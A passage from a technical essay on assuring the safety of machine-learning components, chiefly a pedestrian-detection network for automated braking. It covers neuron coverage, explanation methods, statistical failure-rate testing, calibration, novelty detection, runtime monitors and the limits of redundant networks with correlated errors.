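A stricter measure could require tests to reach every possible combination of neurons being on or off. In this range there are only two, because *h*₂ is always on. Tests at 0.4 and 0.6 cover both, and both give *y* = 0.6. Yet the network violates the requirement for every reading below 0.3, and at *x* = 0.1 the output is 0.9. The output varies within each combination, so one test doesn't reveal the worst value.

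*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general reason for doubt. A variable in a program has a meaning, such as the distance to an object, but a neuron usually has no clear meaning. Measures that treat neurons like parts of a program may therefore have no connection with the property under test. This argument is theoretical and leaves open whether tests chosen for neuron coverage find more faults in practice. To find out, engineers could compare them with an equal number of randomly chosen tests on a network with known faults.

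The objection applies to more than neuron coverage. In ordinary software, a line that no test reaches means that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there. Engineers can't trace an unused neuron to a specific problem like these. They can instead measure coverage of the driving conditions described earlier, such as clothing, light and distance, and take pictures to fill any gaps. Structural coverage remains useful for the ordinary software around the network, including the code that decides when to brake.

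### Inspection: tracing and explaining behaviour

Safety engineers also read the design. They keep a record that links each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This is called traceability. It lets a reviewer check that each requirement has been implemented and that each line of code serves a requirement, since a line that serves none may be an unintended function.

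For an ML component, traceability links lead to data and test results instead of code. For example, a requirement to detect people with umbrellas can be linked to training pictures, separate test pictures and a measured miss rate, all of which an assessor can check. But nobody can trace a weight back to a requirement, so the assessor has no place to start looking for unintended functions.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls this mixing of behaviours non-separability. In the example of umbrellas and road signs, an engineer couldn't assign the shared weight to the umbrella requirement and review it separately. Inspection is easier where science describes how the inputs determine the output, because a reviewer can compare the model with the known relationship, but there is no scientific theory of what pedestrians look like.

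Explanation methods are meant to show what a network responded to. One simple method covers each part of a picture in turn with a grey patch and records how far the network's confidence falls. With a grid of 20 by 20 patches, this takes 400 runs, or about 13 seconds at 30 pictures a second. The result is a heat map of the areas that most affected its confidence. If the confidence that a pedestrian is present falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the patch covers the person, but to 0.3 when it covers the crossing stripes, the network may have learned to look for crossings.

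A heat map can suggest that a network relies on the background, but engineers need an experiment to test this. In an invented example, the network detects 970 of 1,000 people on crossings, but only 820 after engineers erase the stripes from the pictures. Because editing a picture can itself cause misses, they also repaint an equally large area of plain road in the original pictures, and the network detects 965. Editing alone therefore accounts for about 5 of the 150 extra misses, and the missing stripes for most of the rest. The same method would have exposed the system that recognised bears by the snow. Engineers could have edited the pictures to put the bears on grass and the dogs on snow, then counted the errors.

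Explanation methods also need controlled tests, because a convincing heat map may have little to do with the network. Engineers can replace the trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If it still outlines the person in the photograph, the method is tracing edges in the image and shows nothing about what the network learned.

Researchers can also test an explanation method by planting a false clue. They train one network on pictures in which every pedestrian appears with a small yellow square in the corner of the picture, and another on the same pictures without the squares. A good method should highlight the corner for the first network and ignore it for the second. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because a yellow square is easier to detect than a subtle clue that nobody expects, such as the texture of a kerb.

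Bensalem and colleagues suggest that developers first search for wrong decisions and for explanations that conflict with human perception, and attempt a formal proof only when neither search finds an error. This order makes sense because a failed search for faults takes little effort compared with a failed proof, and there is no point in trying to prove that a faulty network is correct.

However, an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Each heat map covers a single picture, and people can only spot a false clue if they recognise it as one. If the test car's camera had a faint scratch that appeared in most pictures of pedestrians, an assessor could look at hundreds of heat maps without understanding why the same spot kept lighting up. Reviews of ordinary code have a similar limit, but engineers still rely on them to find faults, and inspecting a network is worthwhile for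 the same reason. Once an inspection has exposed a false clue, the engineers can repeat their experiment as a test on every retrained version.

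## Statistical evidence: how much testing supports a failure rate

Proof and inspection leave most possible pictures unchecked, so an assessor also needs to know how often the pedestrian network will fail on the road. Suppliers usually quote benchmark accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network gets right. Safety standards instead set targets for the probability of failure on demand or the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Benchmark accuracy is measured per picture, not per demand on the brakes, so an accuracy of 99% doesn't mean one failure in 100 demands.

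### From missed frames to missed demands

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 26 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The network must detect the pedestrian before the distance shrinks to 19 metres, which gives it half a second, or 15 images. Suppose also that it misses pedestrians in 10% of images, and that one detection is enough to start braking. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 15 images would be 0.1¹⁵, or one in a million billion.

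Misses usually have causes that last longer than one image, such as a dark coat. If one pedestrian in ten wears a coat that makes the network miss them in every image, and the network always detects everyone else, it misses 10% of images. The benchmark figure is the same as if each image had an independent 10% chance of a miss, but the car fails to brake on one demand in ten.

Bensalem and colleagues equate a network's error rate, weighted by how often each input occurs in use, with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. This works when every input is a separate demand, such as one X-ray per patient. For emergency braking, a demand is a whole encounter with a pedestrian, so engineers should count failed encounters.

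The hourly rate also depends on how often demands occur. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, failing on one demand in 100 means one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. False alarms are different, because any of the 108,000 images in an hour might trigger the brakes. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion

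*p* = −ln(1 − *P*) / (*K* × *t*)

where *P* is the permitted probability of failure in *t* hours, *K* is the number of inputs per hour and *p* is the permitted probability of failure per input. If the car may brake for no reason once in 100,000 hours, and one false detection is enough to cause it, the network may produce one in about 11 billion images.

### How many tests without a failure

Suppose the braking function fails on a proportion *p* of demands, and each test is an independent demand. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.01, engineers need enough tests that a function with *p* = 0.01 would pass them all only 5% of the time:

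(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is close to 3/*p*, and the same rule works for hours of operation.

| Claim | Failure-free testing at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 failure in 100 demands | 299 demands | 459 demands |
| Below 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| Below 1 in a million hours | 3 million hours (340 years) | 4.6 million hours |
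| Below 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Strictly, the calculation only shows that a function that didn't meet the target would rarely pass the test. The probability that this particular function meets the target also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

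Testing can support the failure rates in the upper rows of the table. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England went through 5,000 simulated demands, which supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence. No test before release can support the rate in the lowest row. Yet according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another part of the standard acknowledges that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

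A fleet can complete the required test hours sooner. A thousand cars running the same network share its defects but encounter different pedestrians, so their hours can be added together. Driving day and night, they would complete 3 million hours in about four months.

A single failure changes the calculation. The upper bound on *p* is then the value at which a function would have at most one failure in *n* tests 5% of the time:

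(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

One failure in 299 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Engineers need 473 tests to support a 1% bound with one failure, and 628 with two. They have to choose the number of tests in advance. If they plan 299 tests and add another 174 only when one fails, a function that fails once in 100 demands has a 7.6% chance of passing, rather than 5%.

After a failure, developers repair the fault and then have to decide whether the earlier tests still count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result that it's more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to start again from zero. With the figures above, whether this holds depends on when the failure occurs. Starting again takes 299 tests. Keeping the record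 takes 373 more tests if the failure was on the 100th demand, but only 223 if it was on the 250th. For a retrained network, the old successes shouldn't count at all, because retraining may have made it worse.

### What the formula assumes

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508 sets for statistical testing of functions that are rarely needed. The tests must follow the distribution of real demands, be independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and include an adequate way to detect failures. There must be more than 100 tests, with no failures. The calculation also assumes that the system does not change.

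A reactor protection system can nearly meet these conditions. It normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. Each simulated emergency should end in a shutdown, so a failure is easy to recognise. Tests of ML components seldom meet the conditions as closely.

Ten hours of video contain 1,080,000 images. If the car met 500 pedestrians in that time, and whether the network detects a pedestrian depends mainly on the person, the recording is closer to 500 tests. If the network missed none of them, the recording supports a failure rate below 0.6% per encounter. An engineer who counted every image as a test would claim a rate below 0.0003%. Even the 500 encounters may be too similar to count as separate tests if they all took place on one street on one afternoon.

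Some doubt about whether tests are independent may be harmless. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, under the prior beliefs it considers, the most pessimistic confidence after failure-free testing is close to the confidence that independent tests would give. This is reassuring for engineers who have tried to make their tests independent, but it doesn't justify counting near-identical video frames as separate tests. If 299 tests all use the same picture, a network that fails on 1% of pictures has a 99% chance of passing them all.

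The tests must also match future use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to have the same probability as it will have in operation. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test and operational distributions be identical, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. If a rare combination of inputs in a new installation switches it into that mode, the software will fail, even though its operating record shows no such failure. They also describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors jammed the signal, the software soon stopped working properly.

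No road test can match future driving exactly, so engineers need to allow for the difference. Suppose tests support a failure rate below 0.1%, but 0.5% of future demands are of a kind absent from the tests. If the network failed on all of those, the total failure rate could reach about 0.6%, with most of the failures coming from the untested demands.

Developers often run many versions on the same test set. If 20 versions each fail on 1% of demands, and their errors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 299 tests by luck. Developers can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a lucky pass by 20, which only about doubles the number of tests, to 597. But this works only if they learn nothing except whether a version passed. Once they study the pictures a version got wrong and train on similar ones, they need a new test set.

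Labelling errors can hide real failures or create false ones. If annotators overlook half of the pedestrians the network misses, 299 tests without a recorded failure support a claimed failure rate no lower than 2%. If 1% of the labels wrongly mark a correct answer as a failure, even a perfect network has only a 5% chance of completing those tests without a recorded failure. Engineers should therefore check some of the apparent successes as well as every apparent failure.

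The last condition no longer holds once a network is retrained. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. If a manufacturer released a new network every month and wanted 3 million hours of evidence for each, it would need about 4,100 cars driving nonstop.

### The case against testing alone

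Two papers from 1993 used this arithmetic to make a general argument about critical software. Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

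Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future reliability from how it improved as programmers removed faults. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

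These figures apply to systems that process many inputs per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, could reach the same target after 16 days of testing. This is why engineers could test the reactor protection system so effectively. Missed braking demands are also fairly rare, but the pedestrian network counts as a fast system when testing for false alarms.

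Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use probability to describe the assessor's belief. An assessor who starts with no information, and sees software run for *t*₀ hours without failure, should expect it to survive another *t* hours with probability

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. To conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours, an assessor must first observe a billion hours without failure. Such strict targets can still be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

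They found the same difficulty in test records. In one command and control system, total test time rose almost 12-fold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Reliability grew more slowly than test time because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first.

For many ML components, a much shorter test is enough to show that they fail too often. According to Bensalem and colleagues, failures of ML models are so easy to find that no one can expect a perfect model of a real-world task. A network that missed one pedestrian in ten would have a 99% chance of missing at least one of the first 44 pedestrians it encountered.

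Bensalem and colleagues also model where errors come from. Some arise because training didn't find the best weights for the chosen network, and some because no weights would make that type of network fully accurate. The rest remain even for the best possible classifier, because the data don't determine the answer. For example, a distant person who covers five dark pixels may be unrecognisable to any network. More training can't remove these remaining errors, but a better camera or a second sensor might, so a measured failure rate is more useful if engineers also know which kind of error is most common.

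### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. To show at 95% confidence that their cars did no worse, developers would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h). To measure the rate to within 20%, developers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

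At that time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the same formula, this supported only an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate, so the record provided almost no information about the fleet's death rate.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, since seat belts and air bags would still protect people in driverless cars. He estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough. RAND's figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles gives 1.6 million miles, provided that the cars have no crashes. Google's fleet had already been in 11, though seven were too minor for an official report. Bishop's measure is far more practical, but it assumes that the proportion of crashes that are serious is the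 same for driverless cars as for human drivers. That may not hold if the network fails to detect pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect.

Larger fleets have made the mileage in RAND's argument more practical to reach. At RAND's assumed pace, a fleet of 3,067 cars, the size of Waymo's in November 2025, would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But that evidence comes only after the public is exposed to the risk, and each significant software update weakens it.

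### Prior evidence

If testing alone can't demonstrate the target failure rate, assessors have to combine the test results with what they knew beforehand. Bayesian inference does this by assigning a starting probability to each possible failure rate, then updating those probabilities with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements about the failure rate and uses the least favourable starting probabilities consistent with them.

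Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the quality of the development work, that a function fails on at most one demand in 10,000. The aim is to be 95% sure that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's belief, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. After *n* tests without failure, the confidence is

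0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

| Initial confidence in at most 1 failure in 10,000 | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |

At 50% prior confidence, the assessor needs more tests than the 2,995 in the simple calculation, because the result is the probability that the claim is true, which is a stronger conclusion. At 90%, the assessor needs far fewer. But for a target of one failure in a billion hours, 90% prior confidence in a rate ten times lower would still require 830 million hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 1993 with a target of a million hours and 1,000 hours of testing. The assessor would essentially have to believe that the system met the million-hour target before testing began.

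The prior belief also needs a sound basis. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". An assessor can sometimes argue that a small, carefully checked conventional program may contain no faults. This argument is useful because a faultless program stays faultless however long it runs, but an assessor can't make it for a pedestrian-detection network with known failures. A previous version's record may support a moderate belief about its successor if comparisons between them show few new errors.

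### Simulation and rare events

Simulators can produce demands far faster than road driving can. At Sizewell B, engineers could simulate the temperatures, pressures and other signals that the protection system receives in an emergency. But a simulator for the pedestrian network has to produce realistic images, including effects such as rain on the lens and headlights reflecting from a wet road.

The number of comparisons with reality limits how low a failure rate such a simulator can support. Suppose the network passes a million simulated encounters, which supports a failure rate below 3 in a million in the simulator. Engineers then recreate 1,000 randomly chosen real encounters and find none in which the network fails in reality but succeeds in simulation, which supports a rate of such disagreements below 3 in 1,000. The network's failure rate on the road is at most the sum of the two rates,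 or about 0.3%. Recreating another 1,000 real encounters without finding a disagreement would roughly halve this bound, while passing another million simulated ones would barely lower it.

Rare-event sampling makes either kind of test more efficient by concentrating on dangerous conditions and correcting for their true frequency. Suppose one demand in 1,000 involves a person in a dark coat at dusk in the rain, and the network misses 5% of these people. In 10,000 ordinary tests, engineers would expect ten such demands and probably no more than one failure. If they run 1,000 tests in that condition alone, they will see about 50 failures, enough to measure the rate well. Multiplying 5% by 1/1,000 gives this condition's contribution to the overall failure rate, 5 failures in 100,000 demands.

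The method works only if engineers know the figure of one in 1,000 and have thought to test dark coats. They would still need 60,000 failure-free tests to show that all other conditions together contribute no more to the failure rate than this one does. Rare-event sampling can therefore measure a known weakness with few tests, but it does little to reduce the testing needed to rule out unknown ones.

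### Statistical evidence as a commercial service

Testing companies have begun to offer this kind of evidence for certification. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, announced a partnership with QuantPi, which sells a platform for testing AI. The companies say the platform describes an AI system's behaviour with "statistical guarantees and defined confidence limits", without access to the system's parameters or training data. They also say that a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products under EU law, has formally recognised QuantPi's evidence for machinery. The companies are focusing first on robots and regulated industrial uses.

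The announcement gives no failure rates, sample sizes or test results, so it shows what the companies intend to sell but not how well the method works. Testing without access to the model's parameters isn't a weakness in itself, because the failure-free formula doesn't use them. Testing without access to the training data is more of a problem, because someone has to establish that the data didn't include the test cases.

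Suppose a mobile robot must stop for people, its safety function may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours, and workers cross its path ten times an hour. It may then fail on no more than one crossing in 10 million, and demonstrating this by testing alone would take 30 million independent crossings without a failure. A supplier with fewer crossings would have to state what other evidence supports the failure rate. The test report would also need information that a confidence interval around an accuracy score doesn't provide: a definition of a failed crossing, a justification for the mix of workers, clothing and lighting, the error rate of whatever judged the results, and the exact version of the network.

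## Detecting and containing errors in operation

No feasible amount of testing can show that the pedestrian network never misses anyone, so engineers have to design the rest of the car assuming it sometimes will. Clause 10 of TR 5469, the technical report from ISO/IEC (2024), favors an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on a better model. But the car can respond only to errors it detects. The easiest sign of an error to obtain is the network's own confidence.

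### Calibration

A pedestrian detector usually attaches a probability to each candidate box in an image. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the boxes contain a pedestrian. For example, about 80% of the boxes marked 80% should contain one. The National Academies apply the same definition to predictions of movement. If a component lists the places a pedestrian may go and gives the list a probability of 0.99, the pedestrian must go to one of them 99% of the time.

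Engineers can test calibration by grouping boxes with similar probabilities and counting the pedestrians in each group. The figures here are invented:

| Stated probability of a pedestrian | Boxes | Boxes with a pedestrian | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 790 | 79% |
| 99% | 4,000 | 3,800 | 95% |

The network passes at 20% and 80%, because chance alone could easily cause a difference of one percentage point in 1,000 boxes. It is overconfident at the extremes. Of the boxes marked 99%, 200 were empty, when about 40 should have been. The boxes marked 1% contained 500 people instead of about 100.

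The error at 1% is the more dangerous one. Suppose engineers judge that failing to slow down for a pedestrian is 50 times as bad as slowing down for nothing. If *p* is the probability of a pedestrian, the car should slow down whenever 50 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 2%. The car therefore ignores boxes marked 1%, but it should slow down for all of them because the true probability is 5%.

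Developers can correct the probabilities by replacing 1% with 5% and 99% with 95%. This improves the car's decisions but not the network's ability to tell people from shadows. The correction can also fail for particular groups. A network might be well calibrated over all pedestrians but still overconfident about people in dark coats. The table omits any person for whom the network proposes no box.

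### Novelty and ODD detection

A model's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. ISO/IEC warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. The National Academies therefore want every ML component to have its own novelty detector, which raises an alarm when the component can't reliably process an input.

A common kind of novelty detector uses the network's features, the list of numbers that the network computes for each object on the way to its answer. Similar objects get similar features. The detector measures how far a new object's features are from those of the training objects and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

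This method can miss new objects because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. For example, a network might separate all the pedestrians and cars in its training data by comparing height with width. An upright kangaroo has roughly a person's proportions, so its features would fall among those of the pedestrians and the detector would not flag it. The software would then predict that the kangaroo will move at walking pace, although it can outrun a cyclist. Training on more varied images gives the network more features, but nobody can guarantee that they include the one needed to detect the next new object.

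Testing a novelty detector is also awkward, because once developers have pictures of something novel, such as kangaroos, they will usually want to train the network on them, and then they are no longer novel. The National Academies suggest creating novelties by varying known properties, such as the size, colour and speed of vehicles, and keeping some of them for testing. Engineers can then train the detector on more and more of the rest, plot how its error rate changes, and extrapolate.

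An ODD detector checks whether the car is still within its stated operating conditions. It might combine satellite positioning with a camera that measures light and looks for fog. To train the learned part, developers try to collect examples of every way of leaving those conditions, such as snow, darkness and smoke. Test examples are more likely to be representative if independent teams collect them, but each team can collect only departures that somebody has thought of. This limitation is the reason for Finding 3-7 of the National Academies. Both detectors depend on training data that vary in every important way, and nobody can check before release whether the data do.

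Even a detector with good test results can be hard to use, because departures are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 comes from outside the domain, and the detector recognises 95% of these but also raises an alarm for 2% of ordinary images. In a million images, or about nine hours of driving, the results are:

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 19,980 |
| No alarm | 50 | 979,020 |

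Only 950 of the 20,930 alarms (about 4.5%) are real. The car would get an alarm every 1.6 seconds on average, and a driver would soon ignore them. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. Raising the threshold would achieve this but would also cause more missed departures.

The software can wait until an alarm persists, but as with false pedestrian detections, this doesn't remove false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a wet road that looks like ice. The 50 missed images matter most if they are consecutive, because they would then span 1.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres.

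### Limits, back-ups and reduced operation

Clause 10 describes several ways for the surrounding system to contain an error. One, also called a safety cage, is to supervise the component within fixed limits. Conventional software calculates a safe range of outputs, and the learned component can choose any output within it.

Suppose a learned controller chooses a car's speed, and a trusted sensor measures the free distance *d* ahead. With the braking figures used for the pedestrian network (a deceleration *a* of 8 m/s² and a delay *t* of half a second), the car can stop in time as long as

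*d* − *v*²/2*a* − *v* × *t* ≥ 0

At 19 metres this allows 50 km/h, and at 10 metres only 33 km/h. But a car can't drop from 50 to 33 km/h at once, so a cap on the speed command would act too late if the free distance shrank quickly. The supervisor has to monitor the whole expression and start braking before it reaches zero. Control engineers call such an expression a barrier function. It separates situations in which conventional braking can still keep the car safe from those in which it is too late.

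Such limits work well for components that issue commands. They help much less with the pedestrian network, because when it misses someone there is no output to limit. According to a note in Clause 10, using only one of the clause's architectures is sufficient, but limits alone would not be sufficient for this network.

Engineers can instead let a monitor switch from the learned component to a conventional channel. The monitor might check the inputs, the outputs or the activity inside the network. For a robot arm, the back-up can be as simple as cutting the power. For emergency braking, switching off removes the driver's protection, so a better back-up is radar software that brakes for any large obstacle. The switch must also happen early enough for the back-up to work. If the monitor detects a failure when a pedestrian is 15 metres away, a car at 50 km/h can no longer stop in time.

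Morikawa and Matsubara include this arrangement among their five safety concepts. They argue that if the monitor is sufficiently independent, developers can treat the ML component as unrelated to safety, but must develop the monitor to the SIL or ASIL that the component would have needed. Retraining would also take much less work, because engineers would only have to repeat the integration tests. The argument is sound only if the monitor detects all the dangerous errors the component can make. A monitor that only recognises fog and broken cameras, for example, would not detect that the component had missed a pedestrian on a clear day.

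A system can also reduce its operation in steps, which engineers call graceful degradation. A self-driving car whose camera becomes unreliable could slow to 30 km/h and continue on radar. At that speed it needs 8.5 metres to stop, including the half-second delay, so the radar only has to detect people at less than half the original distance. If the radar fails too, the car can stop at the roadside. Each step needs its own evidence of safety, since an untested reduced mode may be worse than stopping.

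### Redundancy and ASIL decomposition

Diverse redundancy means running several channels that do the same job in different ways. If a car brakes when either of two networks reports a pedestrian, it will miss fewer people but have more false alarms. If it brakes only when both agree, the opposite happens. With three networks, the car can follow the majority.

Clause 10 lists a method that computes each result three times and takes a vote. This guards against a momentary hardware fault but not against an error in the network itself, because a network that misses a person under an umbrella will miss them all three times. The clause therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity by using different teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors.

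Under ISO 26262, engineers can use such independence for ASIL decomposition, in which they split a safety requirement between sufficiently independent parts and develop each part to a lower ASIL. For instance, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements. This is attractive for ML because it seems to let two networks together meet a requirement that neither could meet alone.

ISO 26262 treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe because it is so unlikely. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest treating simultaneous errors by three or more diverse networks the same way. They caution that hardware in critical systems rarely fails and that it is an open question whether networks can err as rarely. They also think each network may still need measures against systematic failures at the original level. In their rough scoring of cost and difficulty, where lower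 is better, redundancy gets 11 points and the monitor gets 7.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose building redundancy into a single large model. In their design, a separate encoder for each sensor converts camera images, laser measurements or depth maps into lists of numbers in a shared format. A transformer, a type of network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input, combines these lists, and decoders use the result to draw boxes around objects or produce driving commands. If the camera fails, the other encoders keep supplying information. Kirchner and colleagues compare the separate encoders to the independent parts in ASIL decomposition, and the combining step to a voter.

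The comparison is weak because everything after the encoders is shared. One bad set of weights there could make the car miss a pedestrian whom both sensors had detected. The implementation Kirchner and colleagues describe has even less separation, because it projects the laser measurements onto the camera's image plane and combines them with the camera feed before a single transformer encoder processes them. The same model also handles the driver's navigation and infotainment requests, so an assessor would want proof that a request for music can't affect the detection of people. The proposal is a concept without test results, and it leaves verifying the independence to future work. It may well make perception more robust, but it offers no basis yet for lowering an ASIL.

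### Do the channels fail independently?

If two channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million. If 5% of each channel's misses are shared, both fail about once in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula

joint failure rate ≈ *ρ* × *p* + *p*²

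where *p* is the failure rate of each channel and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for identical ones. With *p* at 0.001, the correlation has to be about as small as 0.001 before the second channel brings most of its promised benefit.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the premise of independence on ordinary software. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

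Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. But several programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements. The programmers were students working on a single problem, so the amount of overlap may differ elsewhere. The experiment still refutes the assumption that separate development is enough to make failures independent.

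*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises theoretical work from 1985 and 1989 that traced such shared failures to inputs that are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to see, and each of two networks misses 10% of these and no others. Each network then misses one pedestrian in 1,000. Even if neither network influences the other and chance alone decides which hard cases each one misses, both miss the same pedestrian in 1% × 10% × 10% of encounters, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate for independent failures, which would coincide in one encounter in a million.

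*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* also describes a worse case, in which two paths for checking a satellite catalogue imported the same set of constants and so could never disagree about a status code. Two pedestrian-detection networks trained on the same labels have a similar problem. If the annotators did not label seated people, both networks learn to ignore seated people.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circle through all three is far too large when the points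 lie almost in a line.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend majority voting, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. These averages overstate the benefit of voting, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the rest average about 173. Voting is very good at removing the mistakes of one bad program, but it did little about the shared mistake, and nearly a third of the groups still failed in some cases.

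Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between neural networks' errors on small pictures of letters and everyday objects. For pairs of networks trained on the same data, it was between 0.71 and 0.74. Changing the network's design made almost no difference, but training on separate data lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66. With a correlation of 0.6, adding a second network to one that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would remove only about 40% of the misses. The correlation was close to 1 for the pictures on which the networks were most certain, so agreement between two confident networks is poor evidence that they are right.

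Showing the networks different views of the same object helped more, with an average correlation of about 0.25. This supports using different kinds of sensor, since a dark coat that hides a person from a camera needn't hide them from a radar. These networks were simple and made errors on roughly 9% to 34% of the pictures in the tests of pairs, so the figures may not hold for good pedestrian detectors. More recently, Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurance companies, found correlated errors in all three kinds of situation they simulated with real-world data (*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, 2025). The added risk was greatest when models shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large pre-trained model that developers adapt to many tasks). Using two suppliers may therefore provide much less diversity than expected if both fine-tune the same foundation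 model.

Engineers need about as much data to show that their own channels are nearly independent as they do to test the pair directly. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing at 95% confidence that the correlation is below 0.001 takes about 2.7 million tests, compared with 3 million failure-free tests to show that the pair fails less than once in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion about conventional programs at very high reliability, and added that subjective arguments are too weak to justify assuming independence.

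Testing can still support moderate claims about how often two channels fail together. In 100,000 test encounters, two channels that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would each miss about 100. If both miss five of the same pedestrians, engineers have direct evidence that the pair misses roughly one in 20,000, and they can look for what those five had in common.

### Could the monitor replace the component?

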